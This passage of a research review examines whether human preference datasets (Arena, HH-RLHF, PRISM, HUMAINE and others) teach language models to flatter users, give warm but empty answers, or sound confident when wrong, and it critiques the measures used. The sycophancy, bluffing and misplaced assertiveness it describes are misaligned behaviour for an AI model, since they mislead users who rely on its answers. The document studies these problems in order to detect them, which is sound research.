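Several checks suggest that the features are real. In one dataset, some raters had explained their choices. An AI judge matched 60% of 5,000 explanations to at least one of the four features active in the pair of responses being compared, versus 33% for four inactive features picked at random. The researchers also trained a reward model on each dataset to see how predictable the choices were. On average, predictions based on the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, so the features miss much of what raters responded to there.

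### How content fares across datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The five they discuss most, which include Arena, are quite different from one another. In HH-RLHF, raters compared responses from early chat models. In PRISM, participants from many countries talked to 21 models, often about values or controversial topics. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt after an instruction to express diverse values. The Reddit data contain comments by people, and a comment counts as preferred if it received at least twice as many upvotes as the other. These are the features that bear most directly on content:

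| Dataset | Feature | Win-rate change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection in place of a direct answer | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Substantive advice, not brief and enthusiastic affirmation | +6 |
| PRISM | An informative answer, not a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 |
| PRISM | Generic emotional support, not actionable advice | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Concrete suggestions, not ethical or social critique | +36 |
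| Community Alignment | Actionable steps over abstract mindset advice | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | −25 |
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | A brief reply without substance | −12 |

In most of these results, raters favoured content, often by a lot. Informative answers had a 44-point advantage in PRISM, and actionable steps had a 17-point advantage in Community Alignment, which is not what we would expect if raters mainly rewarded pleasant but empty responses.

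The Reddit result for encouragement is the clearest exception, though it is weaker than it looks. The feature would include both "You've got this" and "My landlord did the same, and I had my money two weeks after filing in small claims court", and the second tells the tenant something useful. The voters were also mostly onlookers, who may enjoy a good story more than the person with the problem does. In the same dataset, concise and direct advice gained 31 points. The PRISM result for emotional support also suggests that raters favour content-free responses, but only 13 of the 23 PRISM features passed the significance test, so an effect as small as 7 points warrants some caution.

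The HH-RLHF result for uncertainty is hard to interpret because the feature's description covers both a model that dodges a question it could have answered and a model that honestly doesn't know. The 14 points could come from raters penalising dodging, which rewards content, or from raters penalising honest doubt, which encourages models to bluff. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these labels might learn never to sound unsure. In Community Alignment, by contrast, saying that the answer depends on the user's preferences and circumstances made almost no difference (+1 point).

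A feature's name can also suggest the wrong explanation. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although most of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the prompt, so the raters were probably penalising irrelevant content. For example, one user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended thrift shops.

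Each dataset has its own set of features, so comparing them directly is difficult. Movva and colleagues therefore chose 12 general features and had GPT-5-mini mark which response showed more of each one in 10,000 pairs per dataset. Direct answers with specific details did well throughout, as did headings and lists. Other preferences reversed from one dataset to another:

- A flippant joke in place of substantive advice raised a response's chances on Reddit and Arena but lowered them in HH-RLHF.
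- Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while dislike of an informal tone was the largest effect in PRISM.
- A critical stance that stressed negative consequences helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment.

The joke is the most relevant of these because it is a content-free response that raters choose in some datasets and reject in others. Developers often train on a mix of several preference datasets, so part of the mix may reward content-free responses while another part penalises them.

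### Questions with a correct answer

Movva and colleagues first removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. Raters might judge those responses mostly by correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to capture. The results therefore apply to advice, opinion and conversation, and the method can't detect the most common good reason in the invented audit, which was that the fuller response was wrong.

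*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) kept such questions in. The researchers analysed 128,317 votes from the same two releases of Arena data and had an AI judge score every response for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. They then estimated how much accuracy, length, formatting and tone each contributed to a response's chances of being chosen, controlling for which model wrote it.

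Accuracy had the largest effect. With everything else equal, a typical user chose a response that scored 7 for accuracy over one that scored 3 in 73% of cases. Accuracy mattered less near the top of the scale, where a response that scored 10 beat one that scored 7 only 57% of the time. A response one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time. Tentative wording lowered a response's chances in an otherwise even match by only two or three percentage points, and a positive tone raised them by about one.

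Together, these estimates imply that a response with a few errors would beat one with none, by about 52% to 48%, if it were a standard deviation longer. In the formula's units, dropping from 10 to 7 lowers a response's value by 0.29, and the extra length raises it by 0.39. A score of 3 lowers it by 1.3, more than the same extra length can offset.

Arena's voters notice serious errors more than small ones. About 16% of users seemed to give accuracy no weight, although some of that could be due to mistakes by the AI judge that rated accuracy. A second AI judge agreed with the first on whether accuracy was low, middling or high for 81% of responses.

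Four in ten responses scored a perfect 10, and some of those may have been as vague as "tenants have certain rights". There was no separate measure of how much information each response contained, so raters may have preferred longer responses partly because they contained more information.

### Flipping bad labels

An auditor who finds bad labels can delete those pairs or reverse them. Movva and colleagues tried reversing them on Arena, where the strongest feature was refusal, with an effect of −31 points. They found that in the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response usually declined a toxic request, the other was often unsafe, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one.

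They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these pairs and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, rose from 8.9% with no swaps to 46.2% with 1,000. Guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original labels did much worse than guessing. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change noticeably.

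This is a large improvement for so few relabelled pairs, but the relabelling targeted unsafe responses, not empty ones. In most of these pairs, the refusal had less content than the unsafe response. "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request" gives the user nothing to act on, so the relabelling trained the reward model to prefer less content where that was the right choice. An audit for empty responses should exclude harmful requests first, or it will count these refusals as responses that raters should have rejected.

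It is unclear whether flipping labels would work as well against empty responses. The strongest examples of the refusal feature had much the same fault, so the researchers could flip them as a group. In the invented audit, flipping all 72 wins for the empty response would correct 18 labels and spoil the other 54, including 20 where the reward model would learn to prefer a wrong answer. An auditor would need to read the pairs carefully and flip only those found to be mislabeled, or at least check the facts in the fuller response before flipping a label.

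### Substance and flattery in 49,383 votes

The other large audit is *The State of HUMAINE* by Prolific, a company that sells access to human participants. It covers votes collected up to June 2026 on 51 models, including some of that year's strongest.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how HUMAINE collects its votes. Paid participants in Britain and the United States choose their own topic, and two anonymous models both reply to each message. Participants must take at least three turns before they vote, and a typical conversation had six. In nearly three quarters of the conversations, participants were looking for information, and in about a tenth they asked for personal advice. At the end, participants compare the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust, and then choose an overall winner.

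Prolific had a language model score features of the conversations and compared the scores with 49,383 overall votes. It measured substance by goal achievement, meaning how far the model accomplished what the user wanted. Some votes went to responses that were less effective than their rivals but longer or more flattering, which Prolific calls "cheap wins". Wins on substance, where the more effective response was neither longer nor more flattering, outnumbered these by 2.49 to 1.

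That ratio covers only some of the votes. Prolific reports that the share of contests decided on surface qualities has risen from 6.6% towards 9%. If those are the contests that the ratio counts as won on surface qualities, it probably covers less than a third of all votes, and neither of its two categories fits the rest. The share may be rising because models are improving, so more pairs contain two good answers and raters choose between them based on flattery or style.

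The odds ratios use all the votes. Each one shows how the odds of winning change when a response has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

| Feature | Odds ratio, all models pooled | Odds ratio, allowing for model strength | Chance of winning an otherwise even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

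The pooled column combines the effect of sycophancy with other differences between models, because a model that flatters more may also be better or worse in other ways. The next column adds an overall strength for each model, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, and so estimates the effect of the response itself. This reduces the sycophancy effect by about 60%, from 0.29 to 0.11 on the formula's logarithmic scale. The remaining effect is small but probably real, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 1.15 when expressed as an odds ratio. Sycophancy scores were almost unrelated to substance scores, so greater usefulness does not explain why people chose flattering responses.

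Raters also chose the better-calibrated response, the one whose confidence more closely fitted the evidence, slightly less than half the time (odds ratio 0.91). They were more likely to choose the response that was more relevant to the user's own circumstances (odds ratio 1.21), and most of that advantage remained after adjusting for goal achievement. In the tenant's case, a relevant response would point out that six weeks is already past the deadline.

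These findings have several weaknesses. A language model produced the scores, so any blind spots it has affect the results. In the earlier data that Petrova and colleagues describe, the AI judge gave 93% of conversations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for goal achievement. If the later scores clustered the same way, they don't distinguish well between good and adequate answers. Both models also receive the same follow-up messages, which a participant may write with the better response in mind. The preferred model's conversation could then read more smoothly, and the judge might score it higher for that reason.

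Goal achievement is also broader than informativeness. A user who wanted sympathy and got it has achieved their goal, so the 2.49 does not measure how often informative responses beat uninformative ones.

Outside researchers can't easily check these findings because Prolific does not release the conversations. It wants to stop developers from training models to do well on them, which is a fair reason, but this also prevents anyone else from rescoring the responses with a better judge. Prolific also sells human judgement, so it has a commercial interest in finding that human judgement is good. It did publish some less flattering results, including that raters rewarded sycophancy and that it could not predict more than about 66% of votes from anything it could measure.

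Prolific showed a language model the outcomes of votes and had it explain them, turned the explanations into features, and then scored those features with the outcomes hidden. Adding the features made the predictions 1.4 points worse. An auditor who already knows the label can invent a reason for it just as easily, so it would be better to hide the label until the auditor has decided which response is better.

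### Why the studies disagree about length

Length had a slightly negative effect in HUMAINE and a clearly positive one on Arena. Zilinskas and colleagues found a smaller advantage on Compar:IA, where each additional standard deviation of length was associated with 8% higher odds of winning after they controlled for formatting and language. Bold text (11%) and varied vocabulary (17%) were better predictors. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared responses to the same prompt in PRISM and found that features such as length, formatting and the language of refusal predicted ratings at least as well as text measures meant to capture qualities like factuality and helpfulness.

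The typical length of the responses may be part of the explanation. Half of the PRISM responses had 57 words or fewer, so a longer response was often one that answered the question instead of dismissing it. The Arena responses that Fradkin and colleagues studied averaged 800 tokens. HUMAINE's participants had to read two models' replies for at least three turns, which probably made them less patient with padding. HUMAINE also included much newer models, few of which give answers that are too short. None of the studies tested these explanations, so an auditor should estimate the effect of length in their own dataset rather than use a figure from another.

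Asking raters about their general priorities may not help much in predicting their choices. Chen and colleagues found that stated priorities, such as factuality or creativity, did not predict how much weight people gave to length. Written comments were more informative, because people who had asked for shorter answers did reward length less.

Movva and colleagues and Prolific both measured correlations. Responses that list actionable steps also tend to have numbered lists and to come from a model that has understood the question, and a regression that controls only for length can't show which of these the rater liked. To find out, researchers need rewritten responses like the ones Bharadwaj and colleagues used. But the correlation may matter more than the cause for predicting what a model will learn. As Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature that predicts the labels even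 if no rater chose a response because of it.

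## Whether raters reward warmth and validation

The claim that preference data reward agreement goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023). The paper found that sycophancy was common in the five AI assistants it tested, and linked it to human raters and reward models that favoured responses agreeing with the user. Early studies of sycophancy mostly used statements a researcher could check, such as "I think Nice is the capital of France." Such tests can't detect a response that offers only sympathy to a tenant upset about a missing deposit, because the tenant hasn't said anything false.

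### Warm and indirect responses to advice questions

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a test for such cases. They start from what the sociologist Erving Goffman called face, the image of themselves that people want others to uphold. A response can protect a user's face by affirming them or by avoiding anything that might challenge them, and Cheng and colleagues call an excess of either social sycophancy. For each response, GPT-4o answers three yes-or-no questions:

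- Validation: does the response show an understanding of the user's feelings? "That must be challenging" is enough.
- Indirectness: does it suggest things instead of telling the user what to do? "You might want to try..." counts, and "Study harder next time" does not.
- Framing: does it accept the user's assumptions? One person who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. Tips on fearlessness accept the framing, while a reply that calls fear "a valuable friend" challenges it.

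Three experts labelled 150 responses for each question, and GPT-4o matched their majority label on 83% to 88% of them. The experts also agreed with one another far more than Liang and colleagues' participants did about empty rhetoric, partly because they had discussed their disagreements in a pilot round and partly because a sympathetic phrase is easier to spot than a lack of substance.

Cheng and colleagues then compared preferred and rejected responses in preference datasets. Each cell in this table gives the rate among preferred responses, then the rate among rejected ones.

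| Source of the pairs | Validation | Indirectness | Framing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice questions | 38% / 33% | 58% / 54% | 18% / 19% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful half | 4% / 4% | 45% / 51% | 79% / 60% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless half | 6% / 4% | 49% / 31% | 31% / 49% |

On the advice questions, preferred responses were significantly more validating and more indirect, but did not differ significantly in framing. The main text of the 2026 paper gives the number of questions as 1,445, but the counts in its appendix add up to 1,404, the same total as in Cheng, Yu and colleagues' first version, *Social Sycophancy* (2025).

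People supplied most of these preferences. PRISM's participants rated the responses to 946 of the questions, and an AI model rated the responses to the 99 from UltraFeedback. The remaining 359 questions came from LMSys, a collection of real users' conversations with chat models. The LMSys labels are presumably users' votes, but the appendix doesn't explain how the researchers identified the preferred responses there, as it does for the other two datasets.

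The differences are small. Of the responses that contained validation, 38 / (38 + 33), or 54%, were preferred. The five-point difference amounts to about 70 of the 1,404 pairs, with a rough 95% confidence interval of one to nine points. The interval for indirectness barely excludes zero. For PRISM and UltraFeedback, Cheng and colleagues compared the highest-rated response to each question with the lowest-rated one, which probably produces a larger difference than comparing two randomly chosen responses would. GPT-4o's labelling errors make the difference look smaller. If it mislabels 12% of responses regardless of which one won, a true difference of 6.6 points would show up as 5.

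The HH-RLHF results depend on the kind of prompt. Preferred responses were more indirect when both halves were combined, but this comes entirely from the harmless half, which contains many refusals. In the helpful half, which is more relevant to content-free responses, raters favoured the more direct response and showed no measurable preference for warmth. They did favour responses that accepted the user's framing, by 19 points, but they may only have liked getting an answer to the question they had asked. The specific response to the tenant also accepts the user's framing, since it assumes that the landlord owes the money.

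The first version of the study also measured indirect action, which is closer to the subject of this report. Responses counted as indirect action if they recommended only coping or thinking differently and left the user's situation as it was. In one example, a woman wrote that her boyfriend constantly lied to her. A person replied, "End it," while GPT-4o recommended open communication and professional help. Models gave such responses to 53% of advice questions and people to 17%. In the preference data, however, Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in indirect action between preferred and rejected responses. The 2026 version drops this measure.

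The 11 models in the 2026 version validated the user in 72% of their responses to a separate set of 3,027 advice questions, while people did so in 22%. A five-point difference in the labels doesn't obviously explain this 50-point excess, although reinforcement learning can amplify a small preference by rewarding it repeatedly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applies the same three measures to successive versions of each model to find the stage of training at which the excess appears.

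Consistent labels can change how much a model validates. Cheng and colleagues built preference pairs in which the response that matched human practice always won, so a validating response won only where a person had also validated the user. Training Llama-3-8B on these pairs moved its validation rate on advice questions from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below it. Ordinary preference data provide a much weaker signal because a validating response wins only slightly more often than it loses.

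### Whether the user deserved the agreement

Raters can reasonably prefer a response that agrees with the user, such as one that tells a tenant they are right when their landlord has broken the law. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement where the case calls for correction, qualification or resistance. In one of its examples, a landlord ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter fell ill. The tenant plans to create several accounts and destroy the landlord's ratings. A sycophantic response offers sympathy and endorses the plan, adding, "He made his choices." A better response also offers sympathy, but says that fake reviews are different from an honest one and suggests the housing authorities or a lawyer.

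The study also examines AI judges' rubrics and personalisation, but its first part deals with human labels. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, decides how well supported each of the user's claims is, with labels such as valid, invalid, unsupported and contested. It then places the response on a seven-step scale of agreeability $s$, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. The main result for each dataset is the win–loss margin:

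$$\text{margin} = P(s_{\text{chosen}} > s_{\text{other}}) - P(s_{\text{chosen}} < s_{\text{other}})$$

The margin is zero if raters choose the more and less agreeable responses equally often, and positive if they choose the more agreeable one more often. For a yes-or-no measure, the margin equals the difference between the two rates, so Cheng and colleagues' five-point difference is also a win–loss margin.

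Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded 41,783 instances in which the user made at least one claim. Raters in Community Alignment choose among four responses, so the researchers compared the chosen response with each of the others, which produced more pairs than instances. The last column below excludes ties.

| Dataset | Pairs | Chosen response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin (points) | More agreeable, when the two differed |
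|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

HH-RLHF has a larger margin than Chatbot Arena (Arena's earlier name) only because it has fewer ties. When the two responses differed, raters in both datasets chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time. Community Alignment has more ties, probably because a single model wrote all four responses, but its raters had little preference for agreement even when the responses differed. These effects are modest, like the one Prolific estimated for sycophancy in HUMAINE.

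An overall margin can hide a serious problem if raters reward agreement mainly where the user is wrong, so the researchers split the pairs by the kind of claim. These are some of the margins, in points:

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
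| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unsupported, about the user themselves | too few pairs | too few pairs | −7.7 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often largest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the theory that raters teach models to flatter. That fits HH-RLHF fairly well, where the margin in favor of agreement falls from about 15 points on valid claims to 3 on invalid moral ones. It also fits Community Alignment, where several margins turn negative when the user's claim is doubtful. But it doesn't fit Chatbot Arena, where the largest margin in the table is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. The Chatbot Arena margin also rises with the potential harm of wrongly agreeing, from 7.8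 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes, while the HH-RLHF margin falls from 12.5 to 2.9.

The 23.4-point figure for Arena could be quite imprecise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a figure for any group with more than 100 pairs, and with only 100 pairs the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The Arena figure would still be clearly above zero, but the −2.3 in Community Alignment could easily be chance.

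The figure may also reflect something other than a taste for agreement. Arena's voters usually compare two different models, and when a user says something objectionable, one may refuse to help or may lecture them. Movva and colleagues found that refusal was the feature Arena's voters penalized most. Arena's voters also judge responses to their own messages, so someone with an invalid moral view chooses between a model that accepts it and one that tells them they are wrong. By contrast, HH-RLHF's raters were asked only to imagine that they had written the request.

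The AI judge matched the majority verdict of three of the study's authors on 275 of 299 responses. In all 24 disagreements, the judge had labelled agreement inappropriate and the majority had not. However, this check covered only the yes-or-no verdict on inappropriate agreement, while the margins depend on the seven-step scale. Two other AI judges found margins in the same direction, with Community Alignment's again the smallest. Three of the study's authors also helped to create Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best, although the difference between it and the others looks too large for that to explain.

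### A validating response can be full of content

None of these measures shows whether a response is empty, since validation can be the whole response or one sentence before a page of good advice.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, argue that ELEPHANT's validation scorer flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even when the answer that follows is correct and independent. To test this, they took 50 of ELEPHANT's prompts and had GPT-5.6-Luna write two replies to each. Both replies had the same warm opening and the same reasoning, but one ended with the conclusion the evidence supported and the other took the user's side regardless. The validation scorer flagged all 50 sound replies and 48 of the flattering ones. The framing scorer did distinguish them, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones.

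One of the warm replies was flagged despite having a lot of content. A man with an untreated knee injury, no job and no running water is thinking of getting himself jailed for the medical care. The reply begins, "You're dealing with a lot," then says that jail is not a realistic route to treatment. It explains that emergency rooms treat acute injuries regardless of insurance and that county clinics often see uninsured patients. It also recommends writing down when the pain occurs and asking a social worker about Medicaid. The scorer counts this reply as validation, as it would the warm but empty response to the tenant.

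In a second test, Luna answered the same 50 prompts in six styles, five of them meant to reach the right conclusion. These four are the most informative:

| Style of reply | Flagged for validation | Flagged for indirectness | Flagged for framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and correct | 94% | 10% | 70% |
| Cold and correct | 8% | 0% | 76% |
| Correct, phrased as suggestions | 52% | 100% | 84% |
| Flattering | 100% | 16% | 96% |

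The validation scorer responds to warmth and the indirectness scorer to phrasing, whether or not the advice is good. The framing scorer, which separated the first set of replies well, flags most replies in every style. Pulipaka and colleagues do not say that the scorers fail to detect what they are meant to, and they tested constructed replies, not preference pairs. Their criticism does not show that Cheng and colleagues' figures are wrong, but it limits what we can infer from them. The 38% and 33% measure how often responses were warm, and the flagged responses could be as useful as the reply about the knee.

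The tenant's question shows the same problem. The first four rows below are the responses from the start, and the last two are variations on the specific one. We can score them by hand using ELEPHANT's instructions.

| Response to the tenant | Validation? | Indirect? | Content-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and empty | Yes | No | Yes |
| Broad and vague | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confident and empty | No | No | Yes |
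| Specific | No | No | No |
| Specific, with "I'm sorry, that's stressful" in front | Yes | No | No |
| Specific, but with "you might want to" before each step | No | Yes | No |

Neither measure identifies empty responses. The confident response is empty but passes both tests, because "be firm, know your rights and don't back down" is a series of direct commands. The last response fails the indirectness test even though it contains the deadline, the statute and the court.

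ELEPHANT's data suggest that warmth and vagueness are only loosely related. The correlation between validation and indirectness was 0.19 across the models' responses to advice questions and 0.27 across human responses, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A warm response is therefore somewhat more likely to be indirect, but the link is far too weak to use one as a measure of the other, and indirectness is itself a poor measure of vagueness.

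Treating warmth as a fault could also make models worse. Pulipaka and colleagues instructed Luna to reply to 200 prompts without sympathy, using only commands and challenging the user's premises wherever possible. The validation scorer flagged 2.5% of these replies, a nearly perfect score, but the researchers' own AI judge rated 56.5% as failing to respond properly to what the user had shared. One user had found evidence of an affair while grieving for his fiancée's father, and Luna replied with a list of orders about private correspondence.

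That judge decides how serious such a failure is by ignoring the warm words and checking whether the rest of the reply still addresses the person who wrote. An auditor looking for content-free responses could remove the same words and check whether the rest contains anything the person could use. This would remove one or two sentences from the reply about the knee and almost all of the warm response to the tenant.

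### Scoring warmth and content on the same pairs

A study of whether raters reward empty warmth has to score each response in a pair for both validation and informativeness. Validation scores alone can't answer the question, as two invented datasets of 1,000 pairs illustrate. In both, 38% of chosen responses and 33% of rejected ones contain validation, the same rates as in Cheng and colleagues' advice data.

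| Type of response | Dataset A: chosen | Dataset A: rejected | Dataset B: chosen | Dataset B: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and informative | 300 | 180 | 180 | 230 |
| Warm and empty | 80 | 150 | 200 | 100 |
| Plain and informative | 470 | 420 | 420 | 450 |
| Plain and empty | 150 | 250 | 200 | 220 |

In dataset A, raters like warmth when it comes with information, but warm responses without information lose about twice as often as they win. In dataset B, those responses win twice as often as they lose. ELEPHANT's comparison would give the same result for both datasets, even though training on A would teach a model to be kind and useful, while training on B would teach it to substitute kindness for usefulness.

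With both scores available, a researcher could fit a model like the one Movva and colleagues used:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\beta_v \Delta v + \beta_c \Delta c + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $\Delta v$, $\Delta c$ and $\ell$ are the differences between responses A and B in validation, informativeness and length. Suppose validation and informativeness are each scored 0 or 1, A is warm and empty, B is plain and informative, and they are equally long. Then $\Delta v$ is 1, $\Delta c$ is −1, and the probability that raters choose A is $\sigma(\beta_v - \beta_c)$, so they choose A more than half the time only if $\beta_v$ is larger than $\beta_c$. The studies of validation have looked for roughly a positive $\beta_v$, but that alone could mean only that raters prefer the kinder of two equally informative answers. The researcher should also test whether the effect of warmth depends on how informative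 the response is, because this formula assumes that it doesn't.

Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored informativeness. Movva and colleagues' PRISM feature for emotional support instead of actionable advice combines warmth and content, so it can't separate how much raters valued the support from how much they minded losing the advice. HUMAINE comes closest to separating the two, with distinct scores for sycophancy and substance on the same votes. Its two estimates together imply that a response one standard deviation more sycophantic and one standard deviation less substantive than its rival would win about 47% of the time. However, HUMAINE's measure of substance is broader than informativeness.

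Using existing tools, the new study could have one AI judge apply ELEPHANT's validation question and another compare the content of the two responses after a program had removed the sympathetic sentences, so that tone would not affect its verdict. The study should leave out prompts that ask only for comfort. The researchers would need roughly 800 pairs of a warm, empty response and a plain, informative one to distinguish a 55% win rate for the warm responses from 50%. If one pair in ten were of that kind, they would need to score about 8,000 pairs, fewer than half as many as Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded from HH-RLHF alone.

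## Whether raters reward a confident tone

A confident response can be right or wrong, so researchers can test whether assertiveness (how confident a response sounds) misleads raters. "You can absolutely win this" gives the tenant no information about deposits, but it sounds like advice from someone who has seen many such cases.

### An experiment with hidden instructions

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo collected responses from five models, including Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and two versions of Cohere's Command. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. In most conditions, the researchers added a style instruction that the raters never saw. One instruction was to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", like someone very knowledgeable, and another was to write in a "cautious,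 defensive and uncertain" style, like someone unfamiliar with the topic. Two other instructions were to use simple language and to use complex language.

Three separate groups of paid raters judged 1,500 responses. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and the third scored assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 responses themselves for each type of error, to estimate how many errors the raters had missed. These are the shares of responses with a factual error, leaving out refusals:

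| Hidden instruction | According to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Assertive responses contained errors about twice as often as cautious ones, but raters reported errors in them less than a third as often. The raters had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have found many of the errors they missed. They also missed most of the places where an assertive response misrepresented the text it was summarising or describing.

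The researchers' figures come from only about 60 responses per condition (300 across five conditions), so 24.6% is about 14 responses and 12.5% is about six. The gap between raters and researchers was 22 points for assertive responses and 16 points with no instruction, and that difference could easily be chance. The contrast between assertive and cautious responses is stronger, at 17 points, but a rough calculation gives it a margin of error of about 15. More reassuringly, Hosking and colleagues found the same pattern when they ignored the instructions and grouped responses by how assertive the third group of raters rated them.

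Fluent answers may also make people less aware of what they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 participants difficult questions, which they could decline to answer. Some had access to AI advice that the researchers had arranged to be wrong, and these participants almost never declined. They were correct about a third as often as people without the advice, and nearly twice as confident. Paying for accuracy helped, but participants with AI advice still declined far less often than those without it. The participants answered questions rather than rating responses, but a rater reading a confident answer on an unfamiliar subject is in a similar position.

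### Why assertive responses got higher ratings

In the experiment with hidden instructions, overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Raters may have given higher scores because they liked a confident tone, but the correlation alone can't show this.

The cautious instruction changed what the responses said as well as how they sounded, and raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered quality scores more than any other fault, and much more than a factual error did. Cautious responses would therefore have scored worse on average even if raters had no opinion about tone. The cautious responses that did attempt an answer were often shorter and made fewer claims, which is probably why they contained fewer errors.

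For example, one prompt asked how to make sloe gin. Under the cautious instruction, one version of Command replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how distillers make ordinary gin. Under the assertive instruction, it gave a recipe. A rater may have preferred the recipe because it answered the question, rather than because it sounded confident.

Causation could also run the other way, with raters finding a response more assertive because it is good. Under the label "persuasiveness", the rating form asked how assertive and persuasive each response was, and a useful answer is usually more persuasive than a useless one. Raters did let their impression of one quality affect their ratings of another. The researchers sometimes showed them a response that a model had written for a different prompt, and raters marked these responses down for factual errors as well as for relevance,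 although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false.

The study also offers weak evidence that RLHF makes a model sound more assertive. At the same level of quality, Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the larger version of Command, which Cohere had trained on preference scores by another method. The two models differ in many other ways, so RLHF may not be the reason. But Command's results show that a response can earn high ratings without sounding especially confident.

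### Counting hedges in preference pairs

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compiled 76 emphatic expressions, such as "I'm certain", and 105 hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe". They searched for these in four existing preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, and compared the chosen and rejected responses.

| Wording | Chosen responses containing it | Rejected responses containing it |
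|---|---|---|
| Emphatic | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedged | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Emphatic and hedged wording were both slightly more common in rejected responses. In pairwise comparisons, raters chose plain responses 9% more often than emphatic ones, so they did not favor added certainty. They chose hedged responses 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. A hedged response beat a plain one between 45% and 48% of the time, depending on how one reads the 9% figure.

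Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty. But a plain statement already sounds confident, so a model can come across as certain just by leaving out its hedges. In another experiment, the researchers showed 25 people only the opening words of answers to trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer 89% of the time when the opening was emphatic, 86% when it was plain and about 10% when it was hedged.

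These counts are a rough measure. The researchers built their list of expressions from models' answers to multiple-choice questions, so it may miss hedges in ordinary conversation. They did not adjust for length or check whether the hedged answers were right. One of the four datasets is synthetic, as its name indicates, so some of the labels may not be human choices.

The bias looked much larger in an OpenAssistant reward model trained on these datasets. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response scoring 4.03 would beat one scoring −1.86 more than 99% of the time, whereas the raters preferred plain responses only slightly more than half the time. But Zhou and colleagues gave the reward model only openings such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, so its scores may not carry over to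 whole responses.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, ran a similar test with complete answers, using the same OpenAssistant reward model and four newer ones. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". When only the correct answer was hedged, the rate at which models scored it above a wrong one fell by 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model and by 23 to 31 points for the newer ones.

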